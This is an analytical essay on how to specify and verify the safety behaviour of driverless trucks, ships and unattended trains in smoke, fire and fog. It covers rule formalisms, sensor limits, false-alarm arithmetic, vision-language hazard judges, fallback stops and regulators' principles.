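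A rulebook and an "unless" clause can produce the same manoeuvre but different records. With an "unless" clause, a car that crosses the line has broken no rule, because the rule no longer applied. With a rulebook, the car has broken a rule for a stated reason, and an investigator can ask whether that reason was good enough. The passenger exception in section 392.14 belongs in an "unless" clause because it is in the law. If a developer decides that some other duty outranks a traffic law, it is more honest to use a rulebook, because the developer has no power to amend the law.

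Strict ranking also ignores severity. If "stop for a fault" always outranks "drive out of a fire", a vehicle in a fierce fire must stop for a minor fault warning. The engineer can split each rule by severity and rank the parts separately, but this brings back the vague thresholds from the previous section.

### When, then, unless

SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules are defeasible rules written so that people without training in logic can read them. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) credits the format to Townsend and colleagues (2022). Each rule has a default, "when this happens, then do that", followed by any number of exceptions of the form "unless this is so, in which case do something else". The previous section's rule about opening the curtains for a care robot's user has this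 form.

So does a previous evacuation procedure for passenger trains. According to Demetriou, exercises showed that it could take too long. In SLEEC form it reads:

- **When** a passenger train is on fire in the tunnel, **then** drive it to the emergency siding at the exit,
- **unless** it has to stop in the tunnel, **in which case** line up its doors with the escape doors and evacuate everyone at once,
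- **unless** the stop is uncontrolled and the fire divides the train in two, **in which case** blow fresh air towards the longer part, evacuate it, then reverse the air and evacuate the rest.

Writing the procedure this way exposes a gap. If the train makes an uncontrolled stop and the fire is at one end, the last clause doesn't apply, and the middle clause requires the train to line up its doors when it has already stopped somewhere else. The full procedure may well have covered this case, but Demetriou's summary does not.

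The order of the clauses matters more than it appears to in English. In the version that De Sanctis and colleagues use, the software checks the conditions in order, stops at the first false one, and applies the last instruction whose condition was true. One of their rules is for a robot that supervises exercise in a rehabilitation centre. When the patient is not exercising, the robot waits one minute and shows the next exercise, unless the patient did too few repetitions, in which case it encourages her. If it has already encouraged her, it instead asks on its screen what she wants to do. If the exercises have caused her physical problems, it suspends the session and calls a nurse.

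If a patient completes every repetition but hurts her back doing so, the condition about too few repetitions is false, so the software shows her the next exercise without ever reaching the clause about the nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot would respond in proportion and not interrupt sessions needlessly. They leave severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary program. Most people reading the rule in English, though, would expect the clause about injury to apply to anyone who is injured. The train procedure avoids this problem because each condition is a special case of the one before, as an uncontrolled stop is a special case of a stop.

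### Checking SLEEC rules and running them

Two earlier tools, SLEEC-TK and LEGOS-SLEEC, automatically check a set of SLEEC rules for inconsistencies before anyone builds the system. De Sanctis and colleagues translate the rules into an executable formal model, then run it on random inputs to find violations of invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every state. For example, the robot must never be required to open and close the same door at once. Another tool checks the model for rules that set the same item to different values at the same time, and for rules that can never apply.

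The software doesn't treat opening and closing a door, or keeping a train moving and stopping it, as incompatible until a developer writes an invariant that rules out the combination. Random inputs can also miss a rare combination, a weakness that model checking avoids by going through every state of a model. The section on testing covers the value of model checking as test evidence.

The main advance in the 2026 work is that the rules run while the robot is operating. One part of the software turns sensor readings into conditions such as "the user is not exercising". Another uses the rules to work out the robot's obligations, and a third passes these on as tasks that override the robot's existing plans. De Sanctis and colleagues also extended the format so that a rule can have a scope, such as mealtimes, and can delay a response, as with the one-minute rest. A rule can also set a deadline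 with a fallback. For instance, if a sleeping patient has not woken for a meal within five minutes, the robot alerts a nurse.

They tested nine rules on 750 cases with randomly chosen conditions, and the software produced the expected obligations every time. It took 76.1 milliseconds on average and never more than 104. A truck at 100 km/h travels about two metres in the average time, so the delay would matter little in most smoke. In artificial rule sets with up to 1,200 clauses, the time spent evaluating the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. It averaged 15 milliseconds for a set about the size of the largest driving example they cite, with 39 rules.

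The perfect score is good evidence that the software applies the rules as written, but not that the rules are right, because the researchers derived the expected answers from the same rules. The test would therefore count the case of the patient with the injured back as a pass. The researchers asked four academic experts to review the rules, which led to several corrections and one new rule. But all four had published research on SLEEC, and none of the evidence comes from patients or nurses. The humanoid robot in the demonstration also does not yet handle the time limits.

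### How much traffic law exists in logic

Researchers have already formalised a fair amount of traffic law, according to Manas and colleagues. One group used linear and metric temporal logic to write German highway rules, such as keeping a safe distance and overtaking only on the left. Another formalised interstate driving rules from German law and the Vienna Convention, the treaty behind much of the world's traffic law, and later added rules for right of way and traffic lights at urban intersections. A third verified safe-distance rules with a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

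Encoding a whole traffic code takes a lot of work, so researchers usually start with part of one. They have mostly chosen rules about things a car can measure or look up, such as the gap ahead, the colour of a light or which road has priority. The duty to use extreme caution in smoke is unlike any of these examples.

Researchers have also worked on translating statutes into formulas without losing the law's meaning. According to the survey, McLachlan and colleagues rewrite legal text first in structured English and then in logic, and draw the result as a "lawmap" that lawyers can check. This division of labour seems right, since lawyers are more likely to notice a missing exception and engineers a missing time limit.

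### Translating prose by machine

Language models could take over some of this work. *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) measures how well several methods translate English into linear temporal logic. Each translation gets two scores. The first is for logical form, meaning whether the operators are in the right places. The second also requires grounding, meaning that every term in the formula refers to the right thing in the system's own vocabulary.

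The correct form of the sentence "The robot must find the bookbag and then deliver it to shipping" is "eventually (A and eventually B)". The robot cannot use this form until A is replaced by a search for the item it has listed as "backpack" and B by a delivery to the place it has listed as "loading dock". The table gives the results for the test's three subject areas.

| System | Correct form | Correct form and grounding |
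|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted with templates and examples | 42–44% | 26–38% |
| Lang2LTL, an earlier specialised system | 100% | 39–74% |
| GinSign | 100% | 93–98% |

Lang2LTL always got the logic right, but in the warehouse domain more than 60 per cent of its formulas referred to the wrong actions or objects. An engineer who checked only the logical operators would have missed these errors. GinSign does far better by first choosing the action from a list of those the system has, then the objects from a list of the right type. GPT-4.1 dates from early 2025, so current models would probably score higher.

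The test was also fairly easy. It covered traffic lights, search and rescue, and a warehouse, each with four to seven kinds of action or property and at most 175 named objects. The formulas had no time limits. ClarifySTL, the 2026 tool in the previous section, handles times and quantities, but without human help its formulas gave the wrong verdict about one time in six. GinSign and ClarifySTL were tested differently, and neither tool's results would justify putting a translated safety rule into a train before a person has read it.

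Grounding is harder in safety rules because the meaning of their terms may be disputed. In the drive-out rule, "fire" could mean an unconfirmed or a confirmed alarm. In 1996 the two alarms came four minutes apart, long enough for a train at 100 km/h to travel almost 7 km. Ramesh reports that five of the first six detectors gave only unconfirmed alarms, although security guards had seen flames up to six feet high before the train entered the tunnel. A translator that linked "fire" to the confirmed alarm would have produced a good formula that took effect too late.

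### When the system is wrong about the fire

Suppose engineers avoid all these errors and prove that whenever the train's software registers a fire and no danger, it keeps the train moving. The proof covers every combination of conditions in the model. Manas and colleagues note that such proofs exclude specific bad outcomes only "under given assumptions". The largest assumption is usually that the conditions in the model match the world. De Sanctis and colleagues made the same assumption in their main experiment, in which a test program supplied conditions such as "the user is not exercising", so the robot did not have to perceive anything.

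Suppose a driverless truck classifies smoke as a shadow. Its rule is "always (smoke → slow down)", and in its software "smoke" is false. In logic, an "if ... then" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so the truck satisfies the rule at full speed. A runtime monitor that reads the same variable will report no violation, and the signal temporal logic score may even indicate a comfortable margin. The proof is still valid because it covers only whether the decision follows from what the truck's software has registered, not whether the sensors detect smoke correctly.

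## How would the system recognise smoke, fire or fog?

A rule about smoke can help only if the truck can both notice when its own sensors are working badly and recognise signs of danger ahead. These two tasks are easy to confuse, and smoke across the lane calls for both. Mud on a lens degrades the sensing even if the road is clear. A roadside fire whose smoke blows away from the road is dangerous but leaves every sensor working normally.

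### What smoke and fog do to each sensor

Most driverless vehicles carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Fog droplets and smoke particles scatter the light that cameras and lidar rely on. A camera in fog receives less light from the car ahead and more stray light from the fog, so the car fades into the background. In the usual model, a fraction e^(−βd) of the contrast remains at distance d, where β is larger in thicker fog. By convention, visibility is the distance at which 5 per cent of the contrast remains, and at half that distance 22 per cent does.

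Fog affects lidar more because the laser light crosses the fog twice, which doubles the exponent to −2βd. If visibility is 50 metres, the fog removes 95 per cent of the light that would otherwise return from a car 25 metres away. Fog also reflects some laser light straight back to the sensor. If this reflection is stronger than the car's, the lidar records a point in front of the car, where there is no object.

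Smoke and fog have a negligible effect on radar, according to the survey *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025). A car's radar has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, roughly 100 times the width of the largest fog droplets. But radar gives a coarser picture than lidar, so it can't simply replace it.

Thermal cameras detect infrared radiation at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres. Smoke scatters very little of this radiation, so according to *SmokeSeer* (2025) thermal cameras usually give a clear view even when smoke completely blocks an ordinary camera. Very close to a fire, the smoke is hot enough to show up as a heat source, which helps to reveal the fire but may hide what is behind the smoke. Thermal cameras may do less well in fog, because many fog droplets are about as large as the wavelength.

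Much of the evidence comes from simulation. In *FogDrive*, Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) added fog to about 133,000 frames from a driving simulator, at visibilities of 165, 100 and 50 metres. Adding radar to cameras and lidar improved vehicle detection at every fog density. However, they left the radar data free of fog, assuming that real fog hardly affects it, so the result partly follows from that assumption. They also found that training a detector on foggy images worked better than using software to remove the fog first. Standard measures of the restored images' quality were poor predictors of whether the detector would find the cars.

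Experiments in real smoke often measure position error instead of lost range. *AF-RLIO* (2025) tested a small wheeled robot driving outdoors through dense smoke from smoke generators. The smoke greatly reduced the lidar's effective range, and the lidar performed poorly even where the smoke did not fully block its view. Positioning software that used lidar without radar failed immediately. The largest position error in the test was 12.8 metres, more than the width of three highway lanes, compared with 0.55 to 0.67 metres for the other methods.

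Some researchers simulate smoke more crudely, by deleting lidar scans from a recording made in clear air. This imitates a lidar that has stopped working, but not one that reports objects in empty air.

### Noticing that a sensor is failing

Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over*, drove a robot through underground tunnels, with and without artificial smoke. Their software summarises each lidar scan in 12 numbers, such as how many reflections came back, how bright they were, and how far the lidar and radar position estimates differ. A neural network learns to compress and reproduce sequences of these numbers. It is trained only on sequences recorded in clear air, so it reproduces smoky ones badly, and a large error indicates that the lidar has become unreliable.

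The lidar failed differently in each tunnel. In one, reflections kept arriving but grew steadily worse, and the position estimated from them drifted far off. In the other, the lidar stopped delivering scans. The network runs only when a new scan arrives, so it cannot detect that scans have stopped. A separate timer therefore raises an alarm when the latest scan is more than 1.5 seconds old. The software switched to radar in both tunnels and did not switch unnecessarily in clear air.

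This is modest evidence from four runs. Mukherjee and colleagues had no independent record of where the robot was, so in smoke they compared the result with the radar's own estimate. This comparison can confirm that the software switched, but not that the radar's estimate was accurate.

The design would also need to respond faster on a truck. The lidar produced about five scans a second, and each check covers 100 scans. The software averages the last 50 checks, which span ten seconds. A severe fault would trigger the alarm sooner, but a truck at 65 mph travels about 290 metres in ten seconds. Averaging over a shorter time would cause more false alarms. Mukherjee and colleagues set the threshold so that 1 per cent of the checks on healthy training data exceed it. Without averaging, that would cause a false alarm about every 20 seconds in clear air.

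*Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* (Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues, 2021) proposed that rescue drones compare present conditions with those in their vision software's training data. If the software learned to find people mostly in clear weather, the drone should rely on it less in snow and ask a person to confirm what it finds. The paper did not test the idea, but it addresses a fault that the tunnel method could miss, in which the software misreads a good image.

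None of these methods identifies the cause of the problem. Spray, dust, dirt and smoke can all make lidar unreliable. Radar doesn't reveal smoke, because smoke hardly affects it. The truck can still keep to a safe speed without identifying the cause.

*Reading the Fog* (2026), a preprint, describes a way to estimate the maximum distance at which lidar can detect an object. The method uses the points that fog creates near the sensor, which other software discards, to calculate how strongly the air blocks light. It then derives the distance from that, updating it with every frame. A developer could use this distance in the stopping formula. But the estimate is based on the air close to the truck, and smoke tends to be less even than fog. A truck in clear air 200 metres from a wall of smoke would have no such points to use, so it would need to detect the smoke directly.

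### Smoke in the description of the ODD

A truck can detect that it has left its operational design domain only if the developer has described that domain in terms the truck can measure. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), which the British standards body BSI published as PAS 1883, sets out a standard vocabulary for this. It lists "smoke and pollution" under particulates, along with mist and fog, sand and dust, volcanic ash, and marine particles near coasts. It suggests bands for rain in millimetres an hour and gives bands for snow by visibility, but it has none for smoke. Fire is not among the environmental conditions, although developers may add entries.

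An ODD that allows "particulates" commits the truck to driving in everything in that category, including volcanic ash. Leaving the category out does not make the ODD clearer. One of the document's examples, for a trial in London's Olympic Park, gives limits for wind, rain and snow but does not mention smoke or fog.

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), or ISO 34503, is now the international standard for describing an ODD. It drew on BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020) and also covers particulates. BSI withdrew its 2020 document in March 2025 and replaced it with *Operational design domain* (2025), a guide to applying the international standard.

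Khastgir also points out that "visibility" describes what people can see, so it applies directly only to sensors that use visible light. How far another sensor can see depends on its wavelength and on the amount, size and composition of the particles, so two kinds of smoke that look equally thick to a person could affect lidar differently. A developer could write the ODD limit in terms of the truck's own detection range, which is what matters for stopping. A highway patrol or weather service could not check that limit, but it could check one written as ordinary visibility in metres. It would be sensible to specify both.

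The 2020 document requires the system to monitor itself and the ODD conditions while it drives. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), the draft of the international standard, explains that the system must compare the conditions around it with the ODD and predict an exit from the ODD early enough to respond. It could then stop, ask a person to take over or continue with restrictions. According to ISO's summary, the published standard sets no monitoring requirements, so the developer has to decide how early and how reliably a truck must detect smoke.

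### A fire detector in orbit

University of York's *Defining understanding requirements* gives an unusually complete example of such a decision. It concerns ACTIONS, a project in which software aboard a small satellite examines images for fires and alerts the emergency services. The engineers began with two hazards, a missed fire and a crew sent to a fire that does not exist, and wrote four requirements for the whole system:

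- It shall locate a visible fire to within 200 metres.
- It shall inform the emergency services within three hours of the fire starting.
- It shall identify 95 per cent of the visible fires that the satellite's instrument captures in the area of interest.
- It shall raise false alarms no more often than the existing fire alert service.

They then worked out the requirements for the image software. Each pixel covers 30 metres of ground, and they allowed the software to mark points less than six pixels, or 180 metres, outside the real fire. They limited false alarms to 52 a month. The three-hour limit still applied to the whole system, because it depends on how often a satellite passes overhead. The software has its own limit of five seconds per image. The satellite takes 6.6 seconds to cross even the shorter side of an image, about 47 kilometres, so the software can keep up.

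The engineers also listed the conditions in which the requirements apply, excluding night, deserts, the sea, low-intensity fires and any fire smaller than 30 by 30 metres. These limits make the 95 per cent meaningful, because a tester knows which fires to count. They also exclude a burning car, which is too small, and any fire at the time of the Interstate 75 crashes, which happened at night.

The form of these requirements suits a truck well, but the figures would have to change because the truck acts on the result itself. A dispatcher can look at a satellite alert and call someone nearby before sending a crew, whereas a truck that brakes for a false alarm may be hit from behind within seconds. The York guidance addresses false alarms because operators who receive too many may ignore real fires or switch the system off, but a single false alarm can cause harm when a truck acts on it.

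Accuracy to 200 metres is also too coarse to show whether smoke is in the lane or in the next field. The time limit must also be converted into a distance. At 65 mph, with a one-second reaction and braking at 5 metres per second squared, a truck needs about 114 metres to stop, or about 201 metres if the software takes three seconds longer to recognise the smoke. A developer might therefore require the truck to detect smoke thick enough to hide a stopped car at least 200 metres before reaching it, by day and night, and specify how many plumes it may miss and how many false alarms it may raise.

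### Why most alarms would be false

When dangerous smoke is rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector does well on those last two figures. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 trip in 10,000 meets dangerous smoke, and that a detector catches 99 per cent of these cases but raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of other trips. In a million trips, 100 meet dangerous smoke and the detector catches 99 of them. The other 999,900 trips produce about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 1,099 alarms, or 9 per cent, are real.

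In general, if p is the share of trips that meet dangerous smoke, s the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of other trips with a false alarm, then

share of alarms that are real = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Catching every case would raise the result only from 9.0 to 9.1 per cent. The table shows, for a million trips, that other changes have a much larger effect.

| Case | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real | Missed |
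|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 99 | 1,000 | 9% | 1 |
| False alarms on 0.01% of other trips | 99 | 100 | 50% | 1 |
| Two such detectors with independent errors, both must agree | 98 | 1 | 99% | 2 |
| Original detector, smoke on 1 trip in 100 | 9,900 | 990 | 91% | 100 |

The third row assumes that the two detectors make independent errors, which real detectors seldom do. Steam from a factory, for example, can mislead both a camera and a lidar. If the second detector repeats a tenth of the first one's false alarms, about 100 false alarms remain and only half of all alarms are real.

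The last row uses the same detector as the first, but in a region where wildfires are burning. An alarm there is much more likely to be correct, so the truck should take account of fire warnings and reports from other drivers. The trooper's warning on Interstate 75 was this kind of information.

The figures also apply to whole trips, whereas developers often test detectors on single images. A one-hour trip at ten images a second contains 36,000 images. If errors on different images were independent, limiting false alarms to 0.1 per cent of trips would require an error rate of about one in 36 million images. Errors on neighbouring images tend to occur together, so the requirement is less strict than that, but an accuracy of 99.9 per cent per image would still be far from enough.

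A detector whose alarms are mostly false can still be useful if the first response is mild. Easing off slightly 1,000 times to catch 99 dangerous plumes may be a good bargain, but stopping in a traffic lane 1,000 times would not be. (The next section deals with what to do after an alarm.)

### Asking a vision-language model

A conventional detector sorts objects into the classes it learned in training, so it may have no class for a burning sofa in the road. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. It is trained on a vast range of pictures and may be able to report that the sofa is on fire and that traffic should keep away. Interest in such rare hazards has led to tests like COOOL, a collection of dashcam videos described in *Vision and Language* (2026). The hazards in COOOL include animals, debris and smoke, and have no fixed list of labels.

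In one of the most thorough experiments, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025, *Foundation models on the bridge*) tested whether a model could choose a sensible action for a vessel between an alarm and the moment a remote operator takes control. They collected 40 harbour scenes, ten with a fire, ten with a person overboard, ten with a flag warning of divers and ten with an improvised sign. The model received a camera image with several numbered paths, which other software had already checked to make sure they stayed on water. It had to describe the hazard and choose a path or hold position.

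Another language model scored the descriptions from 0 to 1 by comparing them with ones written by people. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.83 and took 5.7 seconds, while GPT-5 at its slowest setting averaged 0.87 and took 59 seconds. Fire was among the easier hazards. Of the answers about fire, 1.4 per cent fell in the worst quarter of all answers, compared with 64 per cent of those about the small diving flag.

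Choosing what to do was harder. At least 11 people rated the possible paths in each scene, and the best model chose a path they generally accepted in 68 per cent of them. Always holding position would have been acceptable in 45 per cent of scenes, and always taking the path furthest to starboard in 50 per cent. There were only 40 scenes, so the margins of error overlap. In simulations of the fire scenes at a speed of one knot, the model's choices took the vessel an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire within a minute, while keeping to its course took it 4.3 metres closer.

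Christensen and colleagues also ran the system five times on a real vessel, and an operator successfully took over by remote control. But a person raised the alarm by hand, and the model took about 30 seconds to respond. All 40 scenes in the main tests contained a hazard, so those tests could not measure how often the model would raise a false alarm in an ordinary harbour.

Results on land are weaker. *BD-HazardVLM* (2026) tested three models on hazards that a defensive driver in Bangladesh should anticipate. The models chose the right category of hazard less than 40 per cent of the time and got the timing right in 1.6 to 12.4 per cent of cases. They gave exactly the right set of actions less than 2 per cent of the time, but this is a strict test because one missing action counts as a failure.

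### How its mistakes differ from a detector's

Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard or Anomaly?*, asked several models to judge separately whether a scene was dangerous and whether it was unusual. The models often mistook unusual scenes for dangerous ones. A conventional smoke detector typically gives false alarms for things that look like smoke, such as steam or dust. A vision-language model may also give one for a man in a carnival costume at the roadside, and a developer will find it much harder to list everything that might trigger the model.

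The wording of the question can also influence the answer. *HazardArena* (2026) tested models as safety judges for robots doing everyday tasks. The models still flagged most of the unsafe cases when given only the text, so much of their apparent skill came from the task description. Adding the image roughly halved false alarms, to 14 or 15 per cent of safe scenes. Images without text gave unreliable results. If a truck used such a judge once per trip and the same rate applied, a million trips would produce at least 140,000 false alarms.

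A system can also answer fluently without recognising the hazard. Some of the worst answers in the harbour test failed to identify the hazard but still advised the vessel to slow down or keep clear. That advice is reasonable almost anywhere, so a tester who marked only the advice would have passed them.

Fog can change the judgement too. *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* (2026) describes a test of how a model's hazard score shifts as researchers add fog, blur or darkness to road images. Its descriptions of danger include pedestrians, debris and stopped vehicles, but not smoke or fire. The test uses fog only to degrade the images. A truck's model must also treat fog as a reason for caution, so a developer would have to test for that as well as for fog's effect on the detection of other hazards.

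Delay is the most obvious difference. *HazardArena*'s judges took between 1.2 and 3 seconds per question. A truck at 65 mph covers about 87 metres in 3 seconds, 166 metres in the 5.7 seconds GPT-4.1 needed, and 1.7 kilometres in 59 seconds. Newer models may answer faster. Designers can also run the model alongside faster software that keeps driving, or query it only after a quick detector has flagged something unusual, as in the harbour system.

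### What would let the judgement carry safety weight

Consulting the model only after an alarm also reduces the base-rate problem. The original detector gives 99 real alarms and 1,000 false ones per million trips. Suppose the model wrongly confirms 14 per cent of the false alarms and correctly confirms 90 per cent of the real ones (an invented figure), and that its errors are independent of the detector's. That leaves 89 real alarms and 140 false ones, so the share of alarms that are real rises from 9 to 39 per cent. But the number of missed plumes also rises, from 1 to 11. Whether this is an improvement overall depends on what the truck does when the model dismisses an alarm.

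It is safer for the truck to slow down as soon as the detector raises the alarm, without waiting for the model. The model may add caution, for example by recognising that a man waving a jacket is warning of a fire, but it should not be able to cancel the alarm by itself. Before the truck speeds up again, its other sensors should confirm that the road is clear for the distance it needs to stop. A wrong "no danger" from the model then does little harm, but a wrong "danger" can still cause a needless stop, so the developer has to measure false alarms on ordinary trips.

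Before relying on the model for more than that, a developer would need evidence that it reacts to the fire rather than to the wording or to the scene's strangeness. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a suitable test for models that both explain and plan a vehicle's movements. The researchers inserted hazards, including roadway fires, into 66 driving scenes and compared the model's output with and without each hazard. An automated judge, which they had checked against human ratings, scored the explanation and the planned path separately. Separate scores can reveal a model that mentions the fire but plans a path towards it. A developer could also add harmless oddities to the same scenes to check that the model does not brake for them.

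Sixty-six scenes would be too few to show that a system catches at least 99 per cent of dangerous plumes. To be 95 per cent confident of that, a developer needs about 300 independent encounters without a miss. If a system encounters a dangerous plume once in 10,000 trips, this would take three million trips, so most of the evidence would have to come from staged smoke and simulation. The evidence would also apply only to the version of the model that the developer tested, with the same instructions and the same time limit for an answer.

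## When should the system stop, carry on or ask a person?

A driverless truck that detects smoke ahead needs a rule for what to do next. A system that cannot continue its trip is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop in a suitable place. For road vehicles, this typically means pulling off to the side of the road, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on how self-driving companies use remote staff. "Minimal" means less risky than the alternatives, so somebody has to identify the alternatives and compare them.

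### Where stopping makes things worse

Suppose a truck is in a traffic lane in smoke so thick that its sensors reach only five metres. The stopping formula still allows it about 13 km/h, and the shoulder begins 200 metres ahead. Assume that 600 vehicles an hour come up behind and that one in 1,000 fails to avoid the truck (both figures are invented). If the truck stops in the lane and the smoke takes half an hour to clear, 300 vehicles will arrive. The chance that at least one hits the truck is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 per cent. If the truck instead drives to the shoulder at 13 km/h, it takes 55 seconds. About nine vehicles arrive, and the chance of a collision is just under 1 per cent.

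Creeping forward is also risky, because someone may have climbed out of a crashed car and be walking towards the truck. Its advantage depends on the distance to the nearest shoulder. If the shoulder is five kilometres away, the truck needs nearly 23 minutes to reach it and most of the advantage disappears. A specification that consists only of "stop if visibility falls below a set value" leaves out both the length of the wait and the distance to a better place to stop.

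Sometimes a vehicle is safe where it stops but harms other people by being there. A driverless car parked across the doors of a fire station is unlikely to be hit, but it may delay a fire engine on its way to a house across town, and the car's sensors won't detect that harm. A truck with a fault should usually stop, but on a railway crossing it should keep moving if it can. FMCSA's question about whether a truck should be able to stop before the tracks covers only the approach. The developer also needs to require that the truck shall not enter the crossing until there is room for its whole length on the far side.

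Developers can mark crossings and fire stations on a map as places where the vehicle may not stop. That doesn't work for a supermarket car park where fire crews have gathered for the afternoon, or for a lane they need for their hoses.

A ship cannot pull over. If its crew stop the engines, it drifts, and in fog other ships still have to detect it. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has been drafting a code for autonomous cargo ships, which uses the term "fallback state" for much the same idea as a minimal risk condition. Designers choose in advance a state for the ship to enter when it can no longer stay within its operating limits. The ship might anchor in shallow water, hold position in a harbour or continue slowly along a busy shipping lane, so it may need several fallback states. The drafters also agreed that every such ship must have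 a human master, who may be ashore. Under the IMO's 2025 timetable, a voluntary code was due in May 2026, and a mandatory one is to take effect in 2032. Until then the code binds no shipowner unless a national authority enforces it, whereas the COLREGs already apply.

### Britain's principles for unattended trains

A train can only stop, continue or reverse, so it has fewer choices than a truck, but a wrong choice in a tunnel can trap hundreds of people. The Office of Rail and Road's *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024) sets out what Britain's rail regulator expects of passenger trains in unattended operation (GoA4). When the regulator began consulting on the principles in 2022, Britain's few such trains were mainly the shuttles at Heathrow, Gatwick and Stansted airports, though Glasgow's subway was being rebuilt to allow unattended running.

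The principles reproduce a table from the standard for automated urban railways, which assigns each task to staff or to the technical system, with more tasks going to the system as the grade of automation rises. The system is responsible for safe speed from the second grade and for avoiding obstacles from the third. Staff detect fire and smoke and handle emergencies up to and including the third grade. At the fourth grade, these two tasks belong to the system "and/or" staff in the control centre, and all the others belong to the system alone.

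The wording "and/or" allows railways to work in very different ways. Software could detect the smoke, choose a stopping place and open the doors, or a controller watching screens could do all of it. The detailed principles mostly favour the controller, as the table below shows.

| Event | What the principles fix | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Fire alarm on the train | The controller receives an alarm, and the relevant camera picture appears at once. | Whether to stop, where, and when to evacuate |
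| Known fire in a station, tunnel or elsewhere on the line | The train may not enter unless an authorised, competent person permits it and records why. | How much heat or smoke is acceptable, and on what evidence |
| Passenger alarm between stations | Controllers must direct the train to stop at the next suitable point or station. | Which point is suitable |
| Safety-critical fault on the train | The train reports the fault to the control centre automatically. | Whether to stop at once or withdraw the train later |
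| Obstacle on the track | The train brakes automatically. A competent person must record the suspected cause, how it was resolved and that it is safe to continue. | What counts as resolved |

The principles are firmest where one action is nearly always right. A train must brake if it detects a derailment or an obstacle in its path. A train stopped between stations may not move again until its onboard system confirms that moving is safe. Engineers can turn each of these rules into a test. An onboard fire has no single right action, because the train might need to drive out of a tunnel or stop in it. For a fire, the principles require an alarm, a picture and plans for prompt evacuation, but they do not specify what the train should do in the seconds before a controller responds.

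The rule about a fire on the line is stricter, because the train may not enter unless someone allows it. That person must record the suspected cause, and must also record that the fire poses no risk to the train and its passengers and that it is safe to continue past the fire or through the smoke. Suppose rubbish is burning beside a tunnel entrance while a train waits outside. The controller checks a camera and writes that the cause is burning rubbish, that the fire is small and well away from the track, and that it is safe to pass. An auditor would find this record complete even if the wind turned a minute later and blew smoke into the tunnel.

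The person must be "competent to make such a decision", but the principles do not define a good decision. They give no limit for smoke, no minimum camera view and no period for which an authorisation remains valid. The Washington manager who reasoned that smoke in an equipment room was not smoke in the station could have entered that explanation in the British record. Control-room staff now make the judgement that drivers once made, but nobody has specified it.

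The Office of Rail and Road left these limits out on purpose. When it opened the consultation, it said the document "expressly does not seek to set out solutions", since the companies that run the railway were best placed to develop them. That is a reasonable policy for a regulator whose principles must suit both an airport shuttle and a Victorian subway. The default of staying out is also valuable. At L'Enfant Plaza in 2015, trains kept moving because nobody stopped them, whereas under the British rule a train would have to wait if the controllers knew of the fire and did nothing. But an engineer can't use the principles as a specification, because they provide only a name and a signature where the limits should be. The operator still has to write those limits.

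### The drivers' union and the regulator's changes

The regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, published its draft *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2022) for comment. Although ASLEF, Britain's largest train drivers' union, has an obvious interest in keeping drivers on trains, its reply in the regulator's *Responses to ORR's January 2022 consultation on draft Goal Setting Principles* supported the general approach and made specific objections.

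The union, ASLEF, complained mainly that the draft did not specify where the "authorised person" would be. After an obstacle alarm at a platform, that person might be standing beside the train or looking at a screen miles away. Cameras have faults and blind spots, so ASLEF wanted the text to require a physical inspection. It also asked what would happen if a train had permission to move but its own system would not confirm that it was safe. Emergencies in tunnels were another worry. An attendant on board could react immediately, but the draft did not explain how staff would reach a train without one. ASLEF expected the pressure to fall on control room staff, who would have to respond to incidents, drive trains remotely and assess problems on the network.

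RSSB, the rail industry's safety body, wanted trains to stop at the nearest station in any emergency, especially a fire on board. It also asked about fires in tunnels and other structures, which the draft hardly covered.

The regulator's answer must be inferred from the changes it made between the draft and the final text. A train that cannot confirm within a set time that it is safe to move now counts as failed, and the operator must begin recovering it. The final text also adds a rule about fires on the line. The draft allowed controllers to respond to a station emergency, including a fire, by having trains run through without stopping. This could have sent passengers through smoke, so the change is a clear improvement. Operators must also prepare an evacuation plan, with timings, for every part of the line, and the plan must be at least as effective as having staff aboard.

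The regulator did not require a physical inspection, and it loosened the draft's rule on forced doors. Under the draft, if someone forced a door open, the train could not restart until an authorised person had intervened on board. The final version requires authorisation, but nobody has to be on the train. The draft would also have had a train stop automatically at the next station after a passenger alarm. In the final version, controllers direct the train to a suitable point. This allows for the next station being on fire, but it gives controllers another decision to make. The principles set no limit on how many trains one controller may oversee.

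### What a remote assistant knows

Companies that run driverless cars and trucks also rely on people elsewhere. In remote assistance, a person gives the vehicle advice or permission but does not steer it. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes how this works at Aurora, a self-driving truck company. A truck may send a request when it meets an unusual road closure or any other "situation that would benefit from a human's judgment". The truck acts on the remote assistant's suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so.

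May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, told the senator that its remote assistants can approve a vehicle's proposal to do something that may fall outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. The assistant then decides whether to allow an exception to the specification, a decision once left to the operator's judgement.

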